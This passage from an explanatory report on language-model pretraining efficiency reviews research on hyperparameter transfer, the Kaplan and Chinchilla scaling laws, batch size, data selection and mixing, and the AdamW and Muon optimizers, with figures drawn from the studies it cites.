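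For a run eight times as long, this square-root rule divides the learning rate by 2.8, while the cube-root rule in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* divides it by 2. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that earlier work found exponents from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on model size. They also disagree with the CompleteP paper about depth. In their experiments, the best learning rate transferred just as well with α = 0.5, which gave a slightly lower loss for the largest model.

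They also asked whether each part of a network should have its own settings. They divided a transformer into 13 types of part and tuned the learning rate, weight decay, starting weights and other optimizer settings for each type, with further adjustments for depth. Random search failed because training diverged abruptly when a part's learning rate went too high, and the limits differed between parts by factors of 10 or more. They instead searched near the best settings they had already found.

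On a model of 50 million weights, the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the separate settings. The researchers then transferred both sets to a model of 1.3 billion weights, trained with about 420 times as much compute, and the advantage fell to about 1.3 times. They do not know whether it shrank because the transfer was imperfect or because separate settings matter less in large models. The larger run took only about 2×10²⁰ FLOP, so the benefit for frontier models could be much smaller still.

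New architectures also need new rules for transferring hyperparameters. Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the original muP passed the usual test of a correct implementation in such models, but the best learning rate still shifted as the amount of sharing changed. If r query heads share each set, the paper's derivation multiplies the learning rate for the key and value weights by (1 + √r)/2. K2-V2 has 64 query heads and 8 sets, so r = 8 and the learning rate for these weights should be about 1.9 times what muP prescribes. The correction improved transfer, but the results remained noisy, and the researchers advise caution.

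### Fitting a formula instead

A lab can also do without muP by measuring how the best learning rate changes with model size. It trains small models of several sizes at several rates, finds the best rate for each size, and fits a formula to extrapolate to the large model. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 report from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. In January 2026 they compared this method with muP in unusually long training runs.

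They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For the fitted formula, they trained four models with 550 million to 3 billion weights on about 120 billion tokens, at six or seven learning rates each. A parabola through the losses gave the best rate for each model, and a second curve predicted how the losses would fall with more data. That curve was accurate for a model of 4 billion weights, predicting a loss of 2.066 at 500 billion tokens when the actual loss was 2.070. The formula for the best rate was:

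best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

Doubling the number of weights, N, lowers the best learning rate by 14 percent, while doubling the number of training tokens, D, lowers it by 22 percent. Using eight times as many tokens roughly halves it, which closely matches the cube-root rule.

For muP, the researchers searched for the best learning rate and starting weights on models with 2 billion parameters, then applied muP's rules for width and later rules for depth, weight decay and run length. They used each method to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The 12-billion-parameter model used 1.3 billion parameters for each token.

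The fitted learning rate performed better than muP's at both sizes. The researchers trained the smaller pair on another 100 billion tokens of high-quality data while lowering the learning rate, as developers usually do at the end of a run. The model with the fitted rate then scored 43.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 42.2 percent for the muP model. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, they scored 42.8 and 40.6 percent.

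This is good evidence that a fitted formula can replace muP, but a poor test of muP's central rule. Width grew only from 512 to 768 in the smaller test and from 640 to 1,280 in the larger one, whereas it grew sixteenfold in the GPT-3 experiment. With increases this small, even a badly wrong width rule would change the learning rate by a factor of two at most. The problem may instead come from the starting weights or from the rule for longer runs, which had to extrapolate further.

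The 26 small runs used to fit the formula took slightly more compute than training the 12-billion-weight model, counting only the weights that each token uses. The method is worth that compute if a lab reuses the formula or applies it to a much larger model, but the researchers did not test how far it extrapolates.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer designs have removed part of the problem that muP solved. Their models rescale queries and keys before calculating attention scores. With this step, the scores did not grow out of control under standard settings as width increased. When the researchers left the step out of the calculation, the scores grew as *Tensor Programs V* had described.

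They also found that choosing separate learning rates for four groups of weights changed the loss by no more than 0.01 late in training, which they call insignificant. This finding conflicts with Apple's result, although Apple tuned many more settings and divided the network more finely. A difference of 0.01 may also matter, since CompleteP's 11.8 percent saving came from a difference of 0.016.

### Savings in tuning and savings in the main run

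The best-known figure for muP, repeated in *σTransfer* (2026), comes from the GPT-3 experiment, where the search took 7 percent as much compute as pretraining. The saving depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Trying five settings on the full model, for example, would have taken five complete training runs. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), which shows that muP also works with the Muon optimizer, estimates that a grid search on a substantially smaller model would take nearly 30 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights.

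No lab would seriously consider either alternative for a very large model. Realistically, a lab would often copy settings from a similar model, as the K2-V2 team partly did, which requires almost no tuning. Transfer should therefore save the most tuning when a lab tries a design with no close precedent. If the lab would otherwise have guessed the settings, the benefit is a lower loss in the main run.

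| Source | What it compared | Largest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tensor Programs V* | Tuning search with the main run | 6.7 billion | Search used 7% as much compute |
| Dey and colleagues, *Cerebras-GPT* | Main runs, muP with standard settings | 2.7 billion | Loss 0.43% lower on average |
| Dey and colleagues, *Don't be lazy* | Main runs, CompleteP with muP | 1.9 billion | 11.8% less compute at the best shape |
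| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | Main runs, separate with shared settings | 1.3 billion | About 1.3 times as fast |
| Zhou and colleagues | Main runs, fitted rate with muP | 12 billion | Fitted rate better; 1.3 and 2.2 points at 4 billion |

muP can make tuning easier and still produce a worse main run. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, models of user activity trained with muP had a loss 0.68 to 0.92 higher than those trained with the default settings, and every other version of muP the researchers tried had the same problem. Gaps that large are unusual and may reflect something particular to those models.

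## How did research on scaling laws and data change what labs train?

A developer can use muP or a fitted formula to choose the learning rate for a model of a given size, but must first decide how large the model should be and how much text to train it on. Labs followed one published answer from 2020, switched to a different one in 2022, and now often deliberately depart from that one.

### Splitting a compute budget

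At six operations per weight for each token (two to process it and four to calculate the gradients), training N weights on D tokens takes roughly

C ≈ 6ND

operations. This is the estimate that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used at OpenAI. With C fixed, a model twice as large can see only half as many tokens.

To find the best split, a developer needs to know how the loss depends on both numbers. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study that produced Chinchilla, fitted this formula:

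L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and the third is from limited training. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the fit, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the corrected constants as E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

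Replacing D with C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero gives the best split:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1 percent more weights and 1 percent more tokens would lower the loss equally, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Because α and β are nearly equal, both of these exponents are close to one half, and the number of tokens per weight hardly changes with the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows where the familiar ratio of 20 tokens per weight comes from. If α and β are both 0.35, the ratio is (B/A)^(1/0.35), which equals 20 when B is about 2.85 times A.

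### Two rules, one budget

Kaplan and colleagues had trained models ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion and found instead that the best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27. By this law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) say in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that this law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

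Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion weights and used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between model size and training data. In one method, they trained models of different sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ FLOP, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best size for each budget. The three methods estimated that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With an exponent of 0.50, ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much data.

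The two rules give very different models at 5.76×10²³ FLOP, the budget of Gopher, DeepMind's predecessor to Chinchilla. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for the best model size is N = 1.3×10⁹ × (C/8.64×10¹⁹)^0.73. The last three rows of the table use the corrected loss formula.

| | Kaplan rule | Gopher as built | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 800 billion | 280 billion | 67 billion |
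| Tokens | 120 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per weight | 0.15 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.185 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted total loss | 2.037 | 1.999 | 1.974 |

The Kaplan model has so many weights that adding more would barely help, while its shortage of data adds 0.185 to its loss. These predictions favour the Chinchilla rule, since the formula comes from the same experiments. But Kaplan and colleagues had themselves noticed a problem near this scale. Beyond about 10¹² weights and 9×10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, their law for compute predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point.

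### What went wrong in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding weights when they counted a model's size, because the trends looked cleaner without them. In Pearce and Song's approximation, embeddings add less than 5 percent to a model with a billion other weights but double the size of a model with 10 million. Leaving them out greatly understates the size and training compute of small models, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it really does. Pearce and Song simulated the 2020 study using Chinchilla's loss formula with the study's range of model sizes and its way of counting. They got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73.

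Porian and colleagues reproduced the error with real training runs, more than 900 of them, on models with up to 901 million weights. They then corrected one choice after another:

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.57 |
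| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

In the 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues warmed up the learning rate over 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Small models did best with about that many tokens or fewer, so their learning rate was too low for most of a short run. They needed extra data to get past the warmup, so the study underestimated the best model size at small budgets. The batch was also too large for small models, which left them only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues knew about the batch problem, and a calculated adjustment for it lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

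Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, because the 2020 study used the same long decay for every run. Both later studies found that the schedule had little effect on the exponent. DeepMind therefore got its better rule from larger experiments rather than a theory of training, two years before anyone properly explained why the old rule was wrong.

The error is also a reason to doubt that publishing research on training always speeds up AI. Pearce and Song think the first rule caused labs to waste a great deal of compute on oversized models. But the paper that proposed the rule also showed that loss falls predictably with scale, which gave labs a reason to build large models at all. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

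### The test against Gopher

DeepMind tested its prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, it averaged 65.1 percent, compared with 54.4 for Gopher. On RACE-h, a reading test from school exams, it scored 82.3 percent to Gopher's 71.6.

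Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two runs at large scale, and the models differed in more than size and amount of data. Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam and a slightly different tokenizer and data mix. Its larger training set may also have contained more of the test material. Still, Chinchilla did better on nearly everything at a quarter of the size, and it took less compute to run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that switching from the first rule to the second was equivalent to having about 3.7 times the compute, assuming that labs had followed the first.

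### Why labs now train past the optimum

The Chinchilla rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute, but a company also pays every time someone uses the model. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to produce a token, so a smaller model is cheaper to run.

The loss formula can be used to estimate when training a smaller model on more data saves compute overall. A model with 67 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.974. A model with 30 billion weights would need 4.8 trillion tokens to match it, which takes about 50 percent more training compute. But the smaller model uses 74 billion fewer operations for each token it processes in use, so after about 4 trillion tokens the savings equal the extra training compute. A popular chatbot can easily process more tokens than that. The calculation extrapolates well beyond the amounts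 of data in the original experiments, so the exact break-even point is uncertain.

Developers now go much further than this example. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists training data amounts that work out at about 290 tokens per weight for Meta's Llama 2 7B, 860 for Google's Gemma 7B and 890 for Gemma 2 9B. Its experiments also show that when a system generates many answers to each question, the best choice shifts towards a smaller model with more training, because running the model takes a larger share of the total compute. The Chinchilla rule is still a useful reference point because the formula behind it lets a developer estimate how much extra training a smaller model needs.

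### Trading time against compute

The number of weights and the number of training tokens determine how much compute a run needs, but not how many days it takes. A lab can finish sooner by using larger batches, which let more chips work at the same time and reduce the number of steps needed. Beyond a certain batch size, though, larger batches barely improve each step.

The reason is noise. The gradient from a single example differs from G, the average gradient over all the data. Averaging B examples reduces the variance of this error to tr(Σ)/B, where tr(Σ) is the total variance for single examples. The gradient noise scale, in its simple form, is the batch size at which the noise is as strong as the signal:

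B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Suppose tr(Σ) is 1,000 times |G|², so the noise scale is 1,000 examples. With a batch of 10, the noise is 100 times the signal, and doubling the batch makes each step almost twice as useful. With a batch of 100,000, the noise is 1 percent of the signal, so doubling the batch doubles the compute per step for almost no benefit.

The critical batch size is the point where these returns begin to diminish. Let S be the number of steps needed to reach some loss and E the number of examples. Kaplan and colleagues confirmed for transformers that the two are related by

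(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of each. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. The equation gives the price of speed:

| Batch size | Steps, relative to minimum | Compute, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |

McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, found that the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks whose critical batch sizes ranged from 20 to more than 10 million. In the 2020 study, a language model's critical batch size depended on its loss and not on its size. The study's formula gives about 270,000 tokens at a loss of 4 and 1.1 million at a loss of 3. A lab could therefore start with small batches and enlarge them during training, and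 could learn much of what it needed to know about batch size from small models. OpenAI's GPT-3 report mentions using the noise scale.

The simple formula rests on assumptions that don't hold for modern language models. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that its derivation assumes training with SGD, whereas labs use Adam, and a loss that curves equally in every direction. They measured the critical batch size directly instead. They resumed training from saved copies of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, using several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each, and looked for the largest batch that did not raise the loss by more than 0.01. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens, for models of both 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The noise scale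 underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model did not follow the same trend.

Merrill and colleagues then trained the 1-billion-weight model again, doubling the batch size twice as the critical value rose. The new run reached a slightly lower loss than the original with 43 percent fewer steps. The model still processes the same tokens, so this saves time but not compute, and only a lab with enough chips can benefit. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) still uses the noise scale to explain why returns diminish, but not to choose the batch size.

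Porian and colleagues also found that very small batches did worse in their runs, although in theory all batches below the critical size should use data equally well. Part of the cause was an Adam setting that controls how long the optimizer averages squared gradients. Small batches needed a longer average than usual.

### Can better examples beat a power law?

In the loss formula, halving the part of the loss caused by limited data takes more than six times as many tokens. Sorscher and colleagues argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) that such slow progress is avoidable. If examples arrive at random, more and more of them repeat what the network has already learned. If a developer could instead rank examples by how much the network would learn from them and keep only the best, each new example would keep adding something, and in theory the error could fall exponentially with the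 number of examples kept. For example, if a network has trained on a million examples and a second million halves its error, a third million would halve it again. Under the formula's power law, those two halvings would take about 44 million examples in total.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) found better than power-law improvement in image classifiers trained on three standard data sets, including ImageNet. This depends on ranking the training examples well enough, and the ten ranking methods it compared varied in quality. The largest gains should also come from keeping only a small fraction of a large pool. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that only score each example fail in this case. When they keep 30 percent of the data or less, performance drops sharply and no longer beats the power law. Nobody has shown exponential scaling in the pre-training of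 large language models.

More modest gains have held up in language models, even after counting the compute that selection uses. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a test for this in *When Data Selection Pays for Itself*. If training on the selected data takes a share α of a full run's compute, selection saves compute only if it uses less than 1 − α of that run. For example, if training on a fifth of the data takes 20 percent of a full run, selection that uses 50 percent brings the total to 70 percent, but selection that uses 90 percent brings it to 110 percent. The model also has to beat one trained on a random subset, which needs no compute to select.

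Two of the data-selection methods they review save more compute than the selection uses. D4, from 2023, removes near-duplicates and spreads the remaining documents across topics. It reached the baseline's performance with about 20 percent fewer steps, which saved about 4,300 GPU-hours before subtracting the 888 used for selection. The study's largest model had 6.7 billion weights. MATES, from 2024, re-estimates throughout training which data would help the model most. For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 25 billion tokens, it needed 43.3 percent of the compute that random selection took to reach the same test results, including the compute used for selection.

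A larger study from Apple researchers, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), selected documents that resemble questions from standard benchmarks. The researchers compared 10 million documents with the benchmarks' training questions, then trained a classifier that needs little compute to score the rest. They trained over 500 models, using from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. Reaching the same performance took 2.1 times as much compute with DCLM-Baseline, a strong filtered data set, and 4.7 times as much with unfiltered data. Some of that gain came from selecting data to suit the same benchmarks used to score the models. When the researchers selected data to suit 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still matched or beat those trained on DCLM-Baseline.

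The gains from filtering seem to shrink as compute grows. In the Apple study, the best models at 10²⁰ FLOP used only the top 3 percent of the data, and the trend suggested using the top 30 percent at 10²³. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested filtering when compute is plentiful relative to data. Its models trained for many passes on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with and without five standard filters. Small models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million weights eventually did best when trained on the whole sample, because the filters had also removed useful information. Some of these larger models even benefited from added documents whose words were in random order.

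Mohri and colleagues extended the comparison to samples of 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion weights. From the trend, they estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on the subset a standard filter keeps at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of Grok 4's training run, and the estimate extrapolates to 24,000 times as much data as they tested. For now, filters save compute, but the best filter for a small model may not suit a lab's largest one.

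### Laws for mixing data

Labs must also decide how much web text, code, mathematics and other material to include in the training data. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers train small models on many mixtures, fit a formula that predicts the loss on each kind of text from the proportions, and use the formula to find the mixture that should give the lowest loss on the tasks they care about.

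This works best if the best mixture stays the same as models grow. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, explains that it always does under the simplest laws, because the mixture changes only the floor that the loss approaches, not the speed of improvement. Under more flexible laws, the best mixture can change with size. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fitted laws to models with fewer than a billion weights and used those laws to predict the best mixture for a model with 8 billion.

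There is evidence that the flexible laws are needed. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) found that some kinds of text that ranked higher in small experiments ranked lower with ten times as much data. Scarce text causes another problem, because a model has to train on it repeatedly and learns less each time. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that a formula that treats all tokens as interchangeable fails completely in this case. Its tests across several kinds of text used a model with only 101 million weights.

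Mixing laws can also save compute before the main run. Developers keep adding and revising data sets, and each change could require a new round of small experiments. *Olmix* (2026) keeps the old proportions for the parts of the data a change does not affect and recalculates only the others. Over five changes, this matched a full recalculation with 74 percent less compute, and the resulting models did 11.6 percent better on tests than models trained without deliberate mixing. That saving applies only to finding the mixture, which takes much less compute than training a frontier model.

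## Has research on optimizers made training cheaper?

Once a developer has chosen a model's size and data, the optimizer determines how much the model learns from each token. AdamW was the standard choice for years, but since 2025 developers of leading open models have switched to Muon for most of the weights. Estimates of the compute Muon saves range from about a tenth to about a half. The lowest estimate comes from the study that tuned the competing optimizers most thoroughly.

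### What AdamW does

With m for the running average of a weight's gradient and v for that of its square, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, give AdamW's update of a weight w as

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

As before, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight's gradient stays at 0.001 and another's at 10. For both, m/√v is about 1, so each weight moves by about η at each step. SGD would move the second weight 10,000 times as far as the first. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight barely moves.

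AdamW differs from Adam in the last term. Adam adds the decay to the gradient, so it also divides the decay by √v, and weights with large gradients decay less. AdamW shrinks every weight by the same fraction. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers never to use plain Adam for language models.

### How Muon changes the update

AdamW treats a layer's weights as a list of separate numbers, although they form a matrix that acts on the layer's inputs as a whole. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix G into separate directions:

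G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … = UΣVᵀ

An input along v₁ comes out along u₁, multiplied by the singular value σ₁. In transformers, the updates from SGD and Adam usually have a few very large singular values and many small ones, so each step changes a layer mainly along a few directions.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the singular values roughly equal. It averages recent gradients into a momentum matrix M = UΣVᵀ, drops Σ, and uses what remains as the update:

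W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be too slow. Muon instead uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats this step five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each repetition keeps the directions and turns every singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. A small s grows about 3.4-fold, while the other two terms hold back a value near 1. If M has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, the division gives 0.995, 0.099 and 0.010, and after five repetitions they are 0.70, 0.71 and 0.70. Jordan found that deviations from 1 of up to about 0.3 did no harm.

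Muon trains only the weight matrices inside the network. AdamW still trains the embeddings, the output layer and the weights that are not matrices.

### Why equal singular values might help

The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so an optimizer has to limit the size of each update. Bernstein and Newhouse showed in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) that the best update depends on how its size is measured. If the limit applies to the change in any single weight, the best update moves every weight by the maximum amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam does this when its running averages are turned off. If the limit applies to the update's spectral norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch any input, the best update is Muon's.

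The proof is short. A small update ΔW changes the loss by about

σ₁(u₁ᵀΔWv₁) + σ₂(u₂ᵀΔWv₂) + …

If the spectral norm of ΔW is at most η, no bracket can be lower than −η, so the loss cannot fall by more than η(σ₁ + σ₂ + …). The update −ηUVᵀ achieves this maximum decrease by setting every bracket to −η. Suppose the gradient has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Muon's update lowers the loss by 109η. The plain gradient, scaled to the same spectral norm, lowers it by only 19.9η, because it moves the weights by η in one direction and by only η/10 in each of the other 99.

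This calculation ignores gradient noise and the curvature of the loss. Bernstein and Newhouse prove that the spectral norm limits the effect of curvature, but only for a linear model with a squared-error loss. The best reason to use Muon is therefore how well it works in experiments.

The same norm connects Muon to muP, whose aim is for one step to change a layer's outputs by a similar amount at any width. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, derived muP's rules from this aim using elementary linear algebra. If each of n_in inputs has a typical size of 1, the list of inputs has length √n_in. The change in the n_out outputs should have length √n_out. An update that lines up with the inputs should therefore have a spectral norm of about

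√(n_out / n_in)

For a square matrix this is 1 at any width. An aligned AdamW update has a spectral norm of about ηn, which gives the 1/n rule for its learning rate. Muon's update has a spectral norm of about η at any width, so its learning rate can stay the same. The argument still assumes that updates line up with the inputs, which Kosson and colleagues found to be true only early in training.

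### From a speed contest to Kimi K2

Muon came out of a public contest to train a small GPT-style model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. In October 2024, it helped cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and the next twelve records all used it. The contest format makes it less likely that Muon only beat a poorly tuned baseline, because anyone who could make AdamW work as well would have taken the record.

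Nobody knew whether Muon would work on large models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025), a study from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that the original version lost its advantage as models and training runs grew. Some weights grew so large that they risked exceeding the range that 16-bit numbers represent precisely. Adding AdamW's weight decay solved the problem in a model with 800 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens.

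Moonshot also rescaled Muon's updates to roughly match the size of AdamW's. A typical entry of Muon's update is 1 divided by the square root of the matrix's longer side, or 1/64 for a side of 4,096, while AdamW's entries are typically 0.2 to 0.4. Liu and colleagues multiplied Muon's update by 0.2 times the square root of the longer side, which let them reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay. This departs from the theory, because the update's spectral norm now grows with width. PyTorch, a widely used software library for training networks, offers both Moonshot's scaling and the one from the spectral condition.

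Liu and colleagues then trained five models with 399 million to 1.5 billion weights. They tuned AdamW with a grid search and gave Muon the same settings. Muon needed only about 52 percent as much compute to reach the same loss. The fitted curves were

AdamW: L = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)
Muon: L = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW's loss falls slightly faster with compute, so the curves imply that Muon's advantage shrinks as compute grows. With 10,000 times as much compute, Muon would need about 74 percent of AdamW's compute instead of 52 percent. This figure is rough because rounding the exponents differently would change it considerably.

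Moonshot next used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. It also trained a copy with AdamW and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon model scored 37.2 percent on HumanEval, a programming test, against 29.3 for the AdamW model. Their MMLU scores were almost equal, at 60.4 for Muon and 60.2 for AdamW. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, the Muon model scored lower, at 43.2 against 45.3.

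Later in 2025, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, using a version of Muon with an added safeguard against unstable attention scores. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5. In July 2026, *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* reported that the open frontier mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published recipes used Muon as their main optimizer. Companies with closed models rarely disclose their optimizers, so this evidence covers only open models.

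Developers also had to make Muon run efficiently across many chips. In theory, Muon adds only about 0.5 percent to the arithmetic of training a model like Llama 3 405B, but *Dion* (2025) points out that this figure assumes no chip repeats another's work, and that the software of the time could not avoid such repetition. Engineers have since reduced the extra time Muon takes. *Gram Newton-Schulz* provides a version of Muon's iteration that is up to twice as fast, and NVIDIA measured only a very small slowdown when it trained the Kimi K2 and Qwen3 30B designs with Muon. Muon also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two.

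### What remains after fair tuning

Moonshot's result was one of many. Wen and colleagues list nine other new optimizers that were claimed to be 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW, with seven of the claims at exactly 2 times. They suspected that most of these comparisons had used a poorly tuned AdamW, and tested 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They trained the models on 20 to 160 tokens per weight, which is one to eight times the Chinchilla amount.

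They tuned in three phases. In the first, they took six combinations of model size and amount of data, varied every hyperparameter of every optimizer one at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. In the second, they took six more combinations and retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had differed among the first six. In the third, they fitted formulas to the best values and used them to predict hyperparameters for a model with 1.2 billion weights. For AdamW, a full search at that size lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the predicted values.

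Each speedup was measured by fitting AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens, then calculating how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and the other optimizers that work on whole matrices were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, the Muon model averaged 66.98 percent on ten standard tests, slightly below AdamW's 67.15. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

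A poorly tuned AdamW can easily make a new optimizer look twice as fast. Many papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from GPT-3's published settings, and Wen and colleagues made a model with 100 million weights train up to twice as fast by changing only that rate. Giving both optimizers the same settings is also unfair, because their best settings can differ. AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, and Lion, a similar optimizer, with about 0.6. Sophia's developers claimed a twofold speedup, and they did tune AdamW's learning rate. But their software did not fully shuffle the data, which made the best rate for AdamW unusually low. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million weights.

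Comparisons partway through a run can also mislead. A high learning rate keeps the weights bouncing around, and some of the progress shows only when the rate falls near the end. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the rate fell, so the optimizer that was ahead halfway could finish behind. They criticize Moonshot's study for comparing Moonlight with its AdamW copy before the learning rate had fallen to its minimum.

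Small experiments exaggerate gains too if the advantage shrinks with size, as it did here.

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, found the same problem when comparing two versions of Muon that differed in their weight decay rule. With shared settings, one version appeared to be 1.52 times as compute-efficient as the other. After Xin tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each version, that ratio fell to 1.03. The remaining advantage grew with model size, but the largest model used only 15 million weights for each token.

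### Larger tests in 2026

In later tests, Muon saved more compute than the forecast for 7 billion weights would suggest. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) fitted curves to results from mixture-of-experts models and found that AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach the same loss, and 2.01 times as much as a modified Muon. The largest model had 6.7 billion weights and used 810 million of them for each token.

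Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) ran the largest comparison, reported in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They trained a model with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens and another with 72 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. With AdamW, they used batches of 25 million tokens. With Muon, they used the same batch size in one run of the smaller model and double that in the larger model.

| Test (percent correct) | 30 billion, AdamW | 30 billion, Muon | 72 billion, AdamW | 72 billion, Muon with double batch |
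|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Common-sense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Muon also reached a lower training loss in both cases. Its advantage over AdamW grew with larger batches, which save time. But the researchers matched the typical size of the two optimizers' updates instead of tuning each optimizer separately. For the larger model, only the Muon run started with small batches and increased their size, which may explain part of the difference. Each run used about 5×10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

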